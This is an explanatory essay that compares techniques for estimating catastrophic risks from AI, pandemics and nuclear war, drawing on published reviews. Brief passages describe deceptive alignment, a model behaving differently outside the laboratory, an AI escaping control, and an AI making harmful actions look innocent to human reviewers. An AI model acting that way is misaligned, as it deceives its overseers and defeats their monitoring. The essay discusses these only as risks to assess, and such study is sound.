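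Some of the systems involved divide into parts. A virus laboratory has filters, gloves and sealed doors, so an engineer could draw a tree of the failures that might lead to an escape. But once the virus is outside, its spread depends on how millions of people behave, and their behaviour changes as they hear the news. A war might start because of a faulty radar, but it might also start because a government decides to attack when all the equipment is working. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers don't assemble advanced AI models from parts that they designed and understand individually. A training process adjusts billions of internal values together. An engineer can divide up the safeguards around a model, such as filters and access controls, more easily than the model itself.

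Knowledge of how things fail also varies. Past outbreaks have shown several ways for a pandemic to start, whereas an enemy planning a war will look for an attack that the defenders haven't considered. In Touzet and colleagues' example of FMEA for AI, the failure is "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to have the intended goals but pursues others. An analyst can list this failure on a worksheet because researchers have already described it, but can't tell from the worksheet how many other failures researchers have yet to think of.

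Test data are even scarcer, because nobody can run a nuclear crisis thousands of times and count the failures, as a manufacturer can with a pump. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe a dispute about research that alters influenza viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic from the probabilities that a laboratory worker becomes infected and that biosecurity then fails. Fouchier put different numbers into the same simple model and got a result that differed from theirs by a factor of more than 10 million. Developers can test an AI model's safeguards, but Touzet and colleagues warn that the model may behave differently outside the laboratory.

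Even good data go out of date if the system changes. Fouchier argued that old records of laboratory accidents should be adjusted for better safety standards. Others point to changes that make pandemics more likely, such as air travel, crowded cities and factory farms. Attackers, unlike hardware, also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone who sends fraudulent emails to get into a computer system and uses 100 failed attempts to improve the 101st. An analyst who took those failures as evidence of a low success rate would underestimate the danger.

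Beard and colleagues rated fault trees medium for rigour but low for handling uncertainty. They noted that researchers have used fault trees to study nuclear war and AI, and warned that a model that misrepresents the real system could give decision-makers false confidence.

### Human error

Human reliability analysis is a family of techniques for estimating how often the people in these systems make mistakes. The analyst divides a task into steps, estimates the probability of an error at each step, and adjusts for conditions such as tiredness or a confusing control panel.

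Suppose an operator at the chemical factory has to start an emergency water supply. She misses the alarm 1 time in 100, picks the wrong procedure 1 time in 200 and turns the wrong handle 1 time in 1,000. Any one of these errors stops her, so she fails about 1.6% of the time. If tiredness triples each error rate on the night shift, she fails about 4.7% of the time. The engineer can put these figures into a fault tree next to those for the pumps and the valve.

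Koessler and Schuett excluded these techniques because AGI companies lack dangerous routine tasks. The techniques also depend on records of past errors. An executive's decision about whether to release a new model is important, but there are few earlier decisions of the same kind in which to count mistakes.

Employees who oversee a dangerous AI system, the case in which Koessler and Schuett would reconsider, could build up such records. A reviewer might approve or block hundreds of the system's actions in a shift. The company could insert known harmful actions, count how many the reviewer approved, and check whether the number rose late at night. The result would hold only for harmful actions that resembled the test cases. If the system found a new way to make harmful actions look innocent, reviewers would miss more of them than the tests predicted.

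Laboratory workers who handle dangerous viruses and military crews who watch for missile launches already perform routine tasks of this kind, so the exclusion doesn't extend to pandemics or nuclear war.

### What the trees can still do

In 2017, Barrett and Baum used fault trees and event trees to study a scenario in which a single, extremely capable AI system escapes control and destroys humanity. Koessler and Schuett thought such trees were too simple to give much insight on their own, because the trees reduce a catastrophe to straight chains of events that either happen or don't. An analyst can partly get around the yes-or-no restriction by splitting "the safeguard fails" into several degrees of failure, but the tree soon becomes very large. Feedback is a bigger obstacle, because no straight chain represents the process well when two companies each cut back on safety in response to the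 other. Koessler and Schuett suggested other techniques for such cases, including system-theoretic process analysis.

Touzet and colleagues are more favourable, and recommend event trees and fault trees as a framework for building scenarios. One of their event trees starts with the release of an AI model that can write very convincing fraudulent emails. It then branches on whether someone adapts the model for cyberattacks, whether existing defences detect the attack and, if they don't, whether the attacker gets into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. A fault tree can then examine why the defences might miss the attack. Even without reliable probabilities, a critic can point to a step that seems wrong or a branch that is missing, and the minimal cut sets help the analyst decide which steps to estimate first.

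Trees are also better at comparing two options than at estimating total risk. In the factory example, a valve that fails a tenth as often lowers the probability of losing cooling by 0.9 in 100,000, whether or not the engineer knows about the empty pipes. The NRC uses such differences when a plant's owner proposes a change, and Siu and colleagues note that many uncertainties affect the difference less than they affect either total.

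The comparison can still be wrong if the change affects the missing branch. Suppose the better valve needs twice as many inspections, the crew has to drain the pipes for each one, and this doubles the chance of finding the pipes empty. That would add 100 in 100,000 to the risk, more than a hundred times what the better valve removes.

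## What can a technique say about an event that has never happened?

Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques that neglect tail risks, but this criterion combines three separate requirements: representing the extreme outcome, estimating its probability, and keeping it visible to decision-makers.

Many techniques have only one or two of these. A manager doing a business impact analysis can describe a once-in-1,000-years flood in detail without giving it a probability. A statistician can estimate how often an epidemic would kill a billion people without describing how it would happen. A bank can simulate a market crash correctly and then hide it by reporting only value at risk.

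Estimating the probability is the hardest of these when the event has never happened.

### What a clean record proves

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a clean record of about 80 years. If the probability of nuclear war is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 80 clean years in a row is (1 − p)⁸⁰. To find the highest risk that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, an analyst sets this chance equal to 5%:

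(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

If the risk of war were 3.7% a year, a war would happen about every 27 years on average, but there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of going 80 years without one. An 80-year record without a war is also consistent with an annual risk of 1 in a billion.

*Missing data as data* describes a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. For 80 years without the event, the upper limit is 3.75% a year. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* recommends a formula for small medical trials that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for the same 80 years is 5.6% a year.

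An analyst relying only on the fact that an event has never happened would need about 3 million years of records, during which nothing relevant had changed, to show that its risk is below 1 in a million a year.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Even if a catastrophe has never happened, smaller events of the same type may be common enough to count. Beard and colleagues describe several studies that fit a curve to such events and extend it to larger ones. Researchers have used a power law this way for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares. Under a power law, the frequency of events that kill at least x people is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as x grows.

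Suppose epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people occur once every 10 years. A billion deaths is 100,000 times as many, so the analyst multiplies that frequency by 100,000^(−α) to estimate how often an epidemic would kill at least a billion people.

| Exponent α | Frequency multiplied by | Average time between epidemics that kill at least a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | About 3,200 years |
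| 1 | 0.00001 | 1 million years |

The analyst has to estimate the exponent from past events, which are usually few. With 25 epidemics and a best estimate of 0.75, the 95% range would run from about 0.46 to 1.04, which includes the exponents in both rows of the table.

The analyst also has to choose the type of curve. One study of influenza pandemics that Beard and colleagues cite used an exponential distribution, which falls much faster than a power law. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, going from 10,000 deaths to 20,000 halves the frequency. An exponential curve can match this, but it halves the frequency again for every further 10,000 deaths, so the frequency is practically zero by a billion deaths. An analyst could hardly tell the two curves apart using records of epidemics with 10,000 to 20,000 deaths.

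Extrapolating from even a well-fitted curve requires assuming that the same process produces small and large events. That is plausible for solar flares, but a virus altered in a laboratory may spread in ways that no natural epidemic has. A simple power law also has no upper limit, so it implies a nonzero frequency for epidemics that kill 20 billion people, which is more than the world's population.

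Beard and colleagues rate this kind of simple model low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. They quote the researcher Love, who compared his estimate of the probability of an extreme solar storm with an earlier estimate and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

### Two estimates of the risk from virus research

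An event without precedent may be the last step in a chain whose earlier steps have happened before. An analyst can then multiply the probabilities along the chain, as in an event tree. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, the simplest chain has two steps:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads widely, if a worker is infected)

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) applied this model to experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. Simple epidemic models gave a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread worldwide. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of worldwide spread per laboratory-year.

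A month later, Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* recalculated the risk for his own laboratory in the Netherlands. He pointed out that none of the infections in the American reports involved a virus, and adjusted for his laboratory's precautions.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of infection** | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | Below 14 in a million per person-year |
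| Divide by 10 | Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 1.4 in a million |
| Multiply by 0.35 | Vaccination | 0.5 in a million |
| Multiply by 0.2 | Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 0.1 in a million |
| **Chance of spread** | Earlier estimates | 5% to 60% |
| Divide by 100 | Vaccinated, treated workers release less virus | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Divide by 100 | Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
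| Divide by 2 | The virus has adapted to ferrets | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

Multiplying the two final results gives at most 3 in a trillion per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected an escape less than once in 33 billion years. The highest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is about 33 million times that rate.

Three of Fouchier's factors, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000 in that difference, and all three are round numbers. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much his laboratory's equipment and training improved safety, and assumed a factor of at least 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called this factor arbitrary and said no data supported the 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce the release of virus by a factor of 5 to 8, and only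 if someone noticed the infection in time. They also applied the rule of three to the clean record for viruses, which triples Fouchier's starting rate.

Their most damaging objection is that Fouchier's estimate omits one way an outbreak could start. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dangerous material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless. The first laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine do little to protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. If such mistakes caused an infection once in a million laboratory-years, and 1 in 20 of those infections spread, they would add 5 in 100 million to the yearly risk, more than 1,000 times Fouchier's highest total.

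Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed extra precautions among the reasons their figure might be too high. But a later, more detailed assessment by the research firm Gryphon Scientific came out much closer to their figure than to his. It put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8%. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu viruses in this way in 2017. For 14 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate gives 0.14% to 1.4% a year, while Fouchier's gives at most 4 in 10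 billion. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different sets of experiments.

### Near misses

In a near miss, only part of a catastrophe happens. The precursor incidents at nuclear plants are one example, and Beard and colleagues discuss another, asteroids that pass close to Earth. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact, but it may still contain near misses. A circle with 10 times Earth's radius has 100 times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids should pass through it for each one that hits. If astronomers count 40 in a century, they can estimate 0.4 impacts per century, or 0.004 a year.

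This works because geometry determines what fraction of near misses become impacts. Nothing comparable exists for nuclear war. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) describes a set of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Cuban missile crisis and the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, which officials took 38 minutes to correct. Baum thinks the Cuban crisis clearly came closer to war than the false alert did, but historians disagree about how close many of the incidents came.

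The estimated risk of nuclear war depends heavily on how likely each incident was to become one. As a rough calculation, suppose there were 60 incidents in 72 years. If each had on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a nuclear war, the risk was about 0.08% a year. If the average was 1 in 50, the risk was about 1.7% a year, and there was still a 30% chance that none of the 60 would lead to war. By the rule of three, 60 incidents without a war exclude only averages above about 5%.

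Near misses are most useful for showing how a catastrophe could start. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory outbreaks of smallpox and SARS. The outbreaks show that viruses do escape from laboratories, though none became a pandemic.

### Why nobody finds their own extinction in the record

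If humanity had died out in 1960, nobody would be here to study the historical record, so any record we can study is one in which humanity survived. Some researchers conclude that the record makes extinction look less likely than it is. Beard and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the events this effect hides.

The problem arose in a dispute about particle colliders, the main example in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Some feared that a collider at Brookhaven might create a form of matter that would consume the planet. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, often at higher energies, and that the Moon and the stars are still there. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets,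 all observers would live in places that happened to survive.

Earth's survival can't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to observe a destroyed Earth. "Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?" (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) therefore also uses evidence about when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them, but Earth formed fairly late. The paper concludes that the risk from particle colliders is below 1 in a trillion a year.

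Critics of the anthropic shadow argue that our survival is evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose one theory puts that risk at 1% a year and another at 1 in 100,000 a year. The chance of surviving 500 years is 0.7% under the first and 99.5% under the second. Someone who began with even odds and treated survival as ordinary evidence would end up favouring the second theory by about 150 to 1. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would stay at even odds, because anyone able to ask the question must have survived.

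The disagreement is over whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened. The critics have a good analogy, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. She can reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though she would not have been alive to notice if they had killed her.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters most for events that would kill everyone, and little for most other catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence that such pandemics are rare.

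### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these estimates rest on arguments that may contain mistakes. Ord and colleagues examined how much this matters when the estimate is very small. Suppose X is the catastrophe occurring and A is the argument behind the estimate being sound. If a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, that figure is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, but a decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

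If the catastrophe occurs, the argument is either sound or flawed, so the two cases add up to the total:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000:

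P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The risk is about 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the 1 in a billion that the report calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so a smaller calculated risk would barely change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If that number replaced 1 in a billion, the risk would still be about 1 in a million.

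Ord and colleagues sort the possible flaws into three groups: inadequate theories, models that apply the theories badly, and calculation errors. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium. One study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but one safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is far higher than its upper limit on the risk, which was 2 in a billion a year.

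There is much less evidence about P(X|not-A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk is 2 in a billion. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, as it did in the case Tegmark and Bostrom examined, where their corrected limit was lower than the original one. The formula follows from the rules of probability, but the answer of 1 in a million depends on a number chosen for illustration.

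The formula is more useful for working out what a safety argument would have to prove. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, P(X|not-A)P(not-A), would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

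Extra uncertainty could lower a calculated risk of 30% as easily as raise it. But when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any other value raises the total.

Adding a second, independent argument can make an analysis much more reliable, even though any argument might be flawed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used two arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that dense stars would have captured similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe if those black holes were stable and dangerous. Both arguments rely on modern physics, so they are not fully independent.

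Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion is right, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

### Monte Carlo simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs a model many times with random inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Koessler and Schuett excluded the technique partly because it tends to underemphasize improbable events with severe consequences.

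An analyst could use simulation to estimate how often the chemical factory's two cooling pumps both fail. In each run, the computer draws a random number for each pump to decide whether it fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 1,000, so if they are independent, both fail 1 time in a million. The random error in the number of double failures is roughly the square root of that number. To get within about 10%, the analyst needs 100 double failures, give or take 10, which takes about 100 million runs. With 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance of seeing none.

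Touzet and colleagues describe simulations of thousands of trials, so the charge is fair for an analyst who runs a plain simulation of that size. But the analyst can also use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose each simulated pump fails half the time instead of 1 time in 1,000. Both pumps then fail in about a quarter of the runs. To correct for the higher failure rate, the analyst counts each double failure as (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or 4 millionths, of a failure. A quarter of 4 millionths is 1 in a million, the correct probability, and about 300 runs are enough to get within 10% of it.

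Multiplying two numbers doesn't require a simulation, but a real system is harder to analyze. The analyst has to guess which conditions lead to disaster, and a bad guess may leave out the most dangerous ones.

More runs cannot correct the inputs. If the analyst has left out power cuts that stop both pumps, the simulation is missing a branch, like the engineer's fault tree, and repeating it only makes the wrong answer more precise. Touzet and colleagues give the usual warning, "garbage in, garbage out". Koessler and Schuett's criticism is therefore a weak reason to exclude the technique. They also gave a better reason, that cross-impact analysis already includes it.

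### Keeping a small probability in view

An analyst can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe well and then plot it so that readers can't see it. Koessler and Schuett excluded S-curves for neglecting low-probability risks, but the problem is how the analyst draws the curve. One type of S-curve shows the probability that losses stay below each possible amount, and it rises towards 100%. On an ordinary scale, nobody can see the gap between 99.9999% and 100%. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve contains the same information, plotted as the probability of losing at least each amount. If the analyst draws it on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold drop in probability takes up the same space, a probability of 1 in a million is easy to see.

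Decision-makers may also dismiss a small probability because it is imprecise. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that they should take a concern seriously on weaker evidence when the possible harm is very large. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against launching, but had no large statistical trials to support their warning. The paper argues that rough expert judgements are often the only evidence available, and that launching and waiting were both choices.

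If tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, anyone could block anything by claiming that it might destroy the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues discuss the case of dropping a pencil. They answer that, since nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, disaster seems just as likely if the person holds on to it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer doesn't work for a far-fetched claim that comes with a specific mechanism, where someone still has to judge how credible the mechanism is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the problem hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

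Baum points out that most organisations that manage risk have a mandate for local and more probable events, and that the leaders of nuclear-armed states seldom think in terms of risk analysis, so even a good estimate may go unused. He suggests looking for measures that decision-makers would want for other reasons. For example, people who switch off the light when they leave a room save money and very slightly reduce the risk from global warming, without needing to know the probability of a climate catastrophe.

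## Which techniques can represent events that affect one another?

The engineer at the chemical factory assumed that her two pumps fail independently. A false assumption of independence does more damage as the number of safeguards grows. Suppose the factory has three safeguards against a gas release, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million:

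1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100, but 5% of those failures come from something that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. All three then fail together about 1 time in 2,000 (5% of 1/100), which is 500 times as often as if they failed independently. An inspector who tested the safeguards one at a time would not detect the difference, because each one's failure rate is unchanged.

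The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth buying. If the safeguards were independent, adding a fourth would cut the risk to 1 in 100 million. But if the power cut would disable the fourth as well, the risk would stay at 5 in 10,000, and the factory would do better to buy a generator.

### Four kinds of interaction

A shared cause is one event that triggers several others, such as a power cut that stops every safeguard. In a chain, one event makes the next more likely. For example, when one pump fails, the other has to work harder and burns out. In a feedback loop, an event's effects act back on its cause. For example, savers who hear that a bank is in trouble withdraw their money, which worsens the trouble and frightens more savers.

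Harm can also occur when every part works as designed. Suppose the factory has a leak detector that shuts the valve when the water pressure drops, so that a burst pipe won't flood the site. It also has a controller that switches from one pump to the other every week to even out the wear. During the switch, the pressure drops for a few seconds. The detector shuts the valve, the cooling stops and the tank overheats. STPA is a technique designed for such cases. The *STPA Primer* calls them component interaction accidents and describes them as increasingly common.

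Fault trees and event trees can represent some interactions. The engineer can add "power cut" to her fault tree as a separate event, and she can follow a chain in an event tree if she bases each probability on what has already happened. But neither tree can contain a loop. And an engineer who only asks how each part might fail won't discover the problem with the leak detector.

### Causal mapping

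A causal map is a diagram of events joined by arrows. A group usually makes one in four steps:

1. List the events that matter to the problem.
2. Put related events together.
3. Draw an arrow from each event to the events it influences.
4. Look for loops, clusters and events with many arrows.

Koessler and Schuett give the example of a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. Missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants who didn't sign up could all raise the cost, so the map highlighted cost overruns.

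If the group marks each arrow with a plus or a minus, it can also tell whether a loop reinforces or corrects itself. A plus means more of one thing leads to more of the other, and a minus means it leads to less. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces itself, as a bank run does, while a loop with an odd number corrects itself. For example, more infections in an epidemic make people more cautious, which leads to fewer infections.

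Koessler and Schuett think causal maps may be particularly helpful for studying competition between AI companies. They also describe Losi's map of how governments might regulate AI, in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation.

The main limitation is that an ordinary map doesn't give the strength of a loop. Suppose two companies decide each year whether to cut their safety testing. Each has a 5% chance of cutting it if the other tested fully the year before, and a 50% chance if the other cut its testing. If *q* is the long-run chance that a given company cuts its testing in a given year, then:

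q = 0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.05/0.55 ≈ 9%

If each company responds to the other's cut with a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the long-run chance is 33%. The map looks the same in both cases, with two companies and an arrow in each direction. Some versions of causal mapping put numbers on the arrows, but people seldom use them.

### Cross-impact analysis

In a cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how each event would change the probability of every other event. The analyst goes through these steps:

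1. List the events, and write them along both the top and the side of a table.
2. Ask experts for the probability of each event by itself.
3. Ask for its probability if each of the other events occurs.
4. Check that the answers are consistent.
5. Simulate many possible futures, and count which combinations occur.
6. Change some of the estimates to find out which events have the most influence.

Ten events require 100 probabilities, 10 for the individual events and 90 for the ordered pairs, and twenty events require 400. Koessler and Schuett warn that the whole process can take several months.

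The consistency check can catch errors that are easy to miss. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a large bank will fail (A) and a 30% chance of a recession (B). The expert also thinks that a recession would raise the chance of a bank failure to 50%. Each figure seems reasonable, but they can't all be right. The bank either fails in a recession or fails without one, so:

P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not-B)P(not-B)

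0.1 = 0.5 × 0.3 + P(A|not-B) × 0.7

P(A|not-B) = (0.1 − 0.15)/0.7 ≈ −0.07

The expert's figures imply that a recession and a bank failure occur together 15% of the time, although the bank fails only 10% of the time. The probability of the bank failing without a recession would then be −5%, which is impossible. If the other two figures are fixed, P(A|B), the probability of a bank failure given a recession, can be at most 0.1/0.3, or one third. The check doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong, so the expert has to reconsider all of them. Figures that pass the check may still be wrong.

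In a typical simulation, the computer picks an event at random and uses its probability to decide whether it happens. It then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events and picks another, until it has decided them all. According to Koessler and Schuett, Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis to produce four groups of possible futures for AI, each with different risks. One had slow progress in a world of protectionism, and another had fast progress led from a non-Western country.

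Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments that the technique is accurate but no empirical studies. They acknowledge that the simulations concentrate on the most likely futures and may neglect catastrophes. They excluded Monte Carlo simulation as a separate technique for the same reason.

Another weakness is that most cross-impact tables contain only pairs of events. Suppose experts fill in a table for the factory's three safeguards, all of which must fail for the gas to be released. Each fails 1 time in 100, and when one has failed, each of the others has a 5% chance of having failed too. Each pair then fails together 5 times in 10,000, but the table doesn't determine how often all three fail. They could all fail together 5 times in 10,000, if a single cause disables all of them, or never, if three causes each disable a different pair and no two of those causes occur together.

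### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is also a diagram of events and arrows, but it gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The analyst usually starts with the outcome and works backwards to its causes, as in a fault tree. A computer can then find the probability of any complete course of events by multiplying together the probability of each event given its direct causes.

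Suppose a country depends on imported grain, and the harvest abroad fails 1 year in 10. The chance that exporting countries ban grain sales is 5% after a normal harvest and 50% after a failed one, because they then want to keep their grain. The analyst estimates the risk of famine for each combination of harvest outcome and export decision.

| Harvest fails? | Exports banned? | Chance of this combination | Chance of famine if it occurs |
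|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 85.5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 2% |
| No | Yes | 4.5% | 1% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 40% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a famine risk of about 2.2% a year. Assuming a 5% chance of an export ban regardless of the harvest would have given 0.5%. The analyst can also update the network with new information. Once the harvest has failed, the risk of famine rises to 21%.

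Any fault tree can be converted into an equivalent Bayesian network, a result Beard and colleagues credit to Bobbio and colleagues. An engineer can then add shared causes and other dependencies to the network. Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks well above fault trees for handling uncertainty, but thought they were harder to build because the analyst has to know the system well enough to provide all the conditional probabilities.

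An event with ten direct causes, each of which either happens or doesn't, needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The most important probabilities may also have the least evidence. In the famine example, 90% of the risk comes from the last row of the table. If the chance of famine in that row is 10% instead of 40%, the total risk drops from 2.2% to 0.7%. A country might have records of many failed harvests but only one or two that coincided with an export ban. Beard and colleagues warn that the modeller's initial probabilities can strongly affect the result when evidence is sparse.

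The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so to represent events that affect one another, the analyst has to make a separate copy of each event for each period. For example, company A's testing this year influences company B's testing next year, which influences company A's the year after. The 9% and 33% for the two companies came from this kind of calculation. If the next period depends only on the present one, the sequence is called a Markov chain. Touzet and colleagues recommend Markov chains for risks that build up over several stages.

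### Does cross-impact analysis capture more complex interactions?

Bayesian networks can usually represent more complex joint effects than cross-impact analysis can. A Bayesian network can include the 40% risk of famine when two things go wrong together, whereas a table of pairs cannot. Koessler and Schuett excluded Bayesian networks because they considered them similar to cross-impact analysis, which they said "takes into account more complex interactions".

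Their reason is more plausible for loops. A cross-impact table has one entry for the effect of a recession on the bank and another for the effect of a bank failure on the economy, so it seems to represent influence in both directions. But if the entries are ordinary conditional probabilities, Bayes' rule fixes the second as soon as the expert has given the first:

P(B|A) = P(A|B)P(B)/P(A)

If the expert lowers the chance of a bank failure in a recession to 20%, the chance of a recession given a bank failure has to be 0.2 × 0.3/0.1, or 60%. The second entry adds no information, so it can't describe a separate influence of the bank on the economy.

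The table can represent influence in both directions if experts rate the strength of each influence, for example from −3 to 3, or estimate how likely one event becomes *after* the other has happened. Koessler and Schuett recommend asking for probabilities instead of ratings, but those probabilities can't describe a loop unless the questions specify the order of events.

Cross-impact analysis also lets experts fill in the table without first agreeing on what causes what, and it needs far fewer numbers than a Bayesian network when many events affect one another. These are good reasons to begin with it, but they don't justify excluding Bayesian networks from a study of catastrophes that happen only when several things go wrong at once.

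### Copulas

A copula is a formula that describes how risks go together, separately from how large each risk is. It is useful when an analyst knows a fair amount about each risk but little about why they coincide. For two losses X and Y, the copula C is the function for which:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here, F(x) is the chance that the first loss is at most x, and G(y) is the chance that the second is at most y. To use a copula, the analyst estimates F and G separately, chooses a formula for C, and calculates or simulates how often both losses are extreme.

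The choice of formula, or copula, matters most for the rarest events. Suppose the harvests of two grain-growing regions have a rank correlation of 0.05, meaning that a good year in one very slightly tends to go with a good year in the other. Two different copulas can give this same correlation. Under a Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve, the slight tendency applies in every year. Under a "shared weather" copula, the harvests are unrelated in 95% of years, but in the other 5% the same weather makes them equally good or equally bad.

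| Event | Independent harvests | Gaussian copula | Shared weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions have a 1-in-100 bad harvest | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Both have a 1-in-1,000 bad harvest | 1 in a million | 1.8 in a million | 51 in a million |

The two copulas' estimates for the rarer event differ by a factor of almost 30. Fifty years of harvest records would hardly be enough to tell the copulas apart, so the analyst has to rely on knowledge of the weather.

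Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for modelling dependence between events without assuming what causes it. For example, advances in AI might lead to both more sophisticated cyberattacks and better defences. But a copula can't predict the effect of an intervention. If two regions' harvests tend to fail together and one region builds an irrigation system, the copula can't show whether they will still fail together.

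### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen because a part fails, but also because a person or a machine gives the wrong command for the situation. The analyst works in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as deaths in the town, and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as an overheated tank.
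2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, what they control, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Ask why the controller might do this.

At the chemical factory, the command "shut the valve" is dangerous if the tank needs cooling and there is no leak. The analyst then asks why the detector might give the command in that situation, and finds that the pressure also drops when the pumps switch over. She can fix the problem by making the controller notify the detector before each switch.

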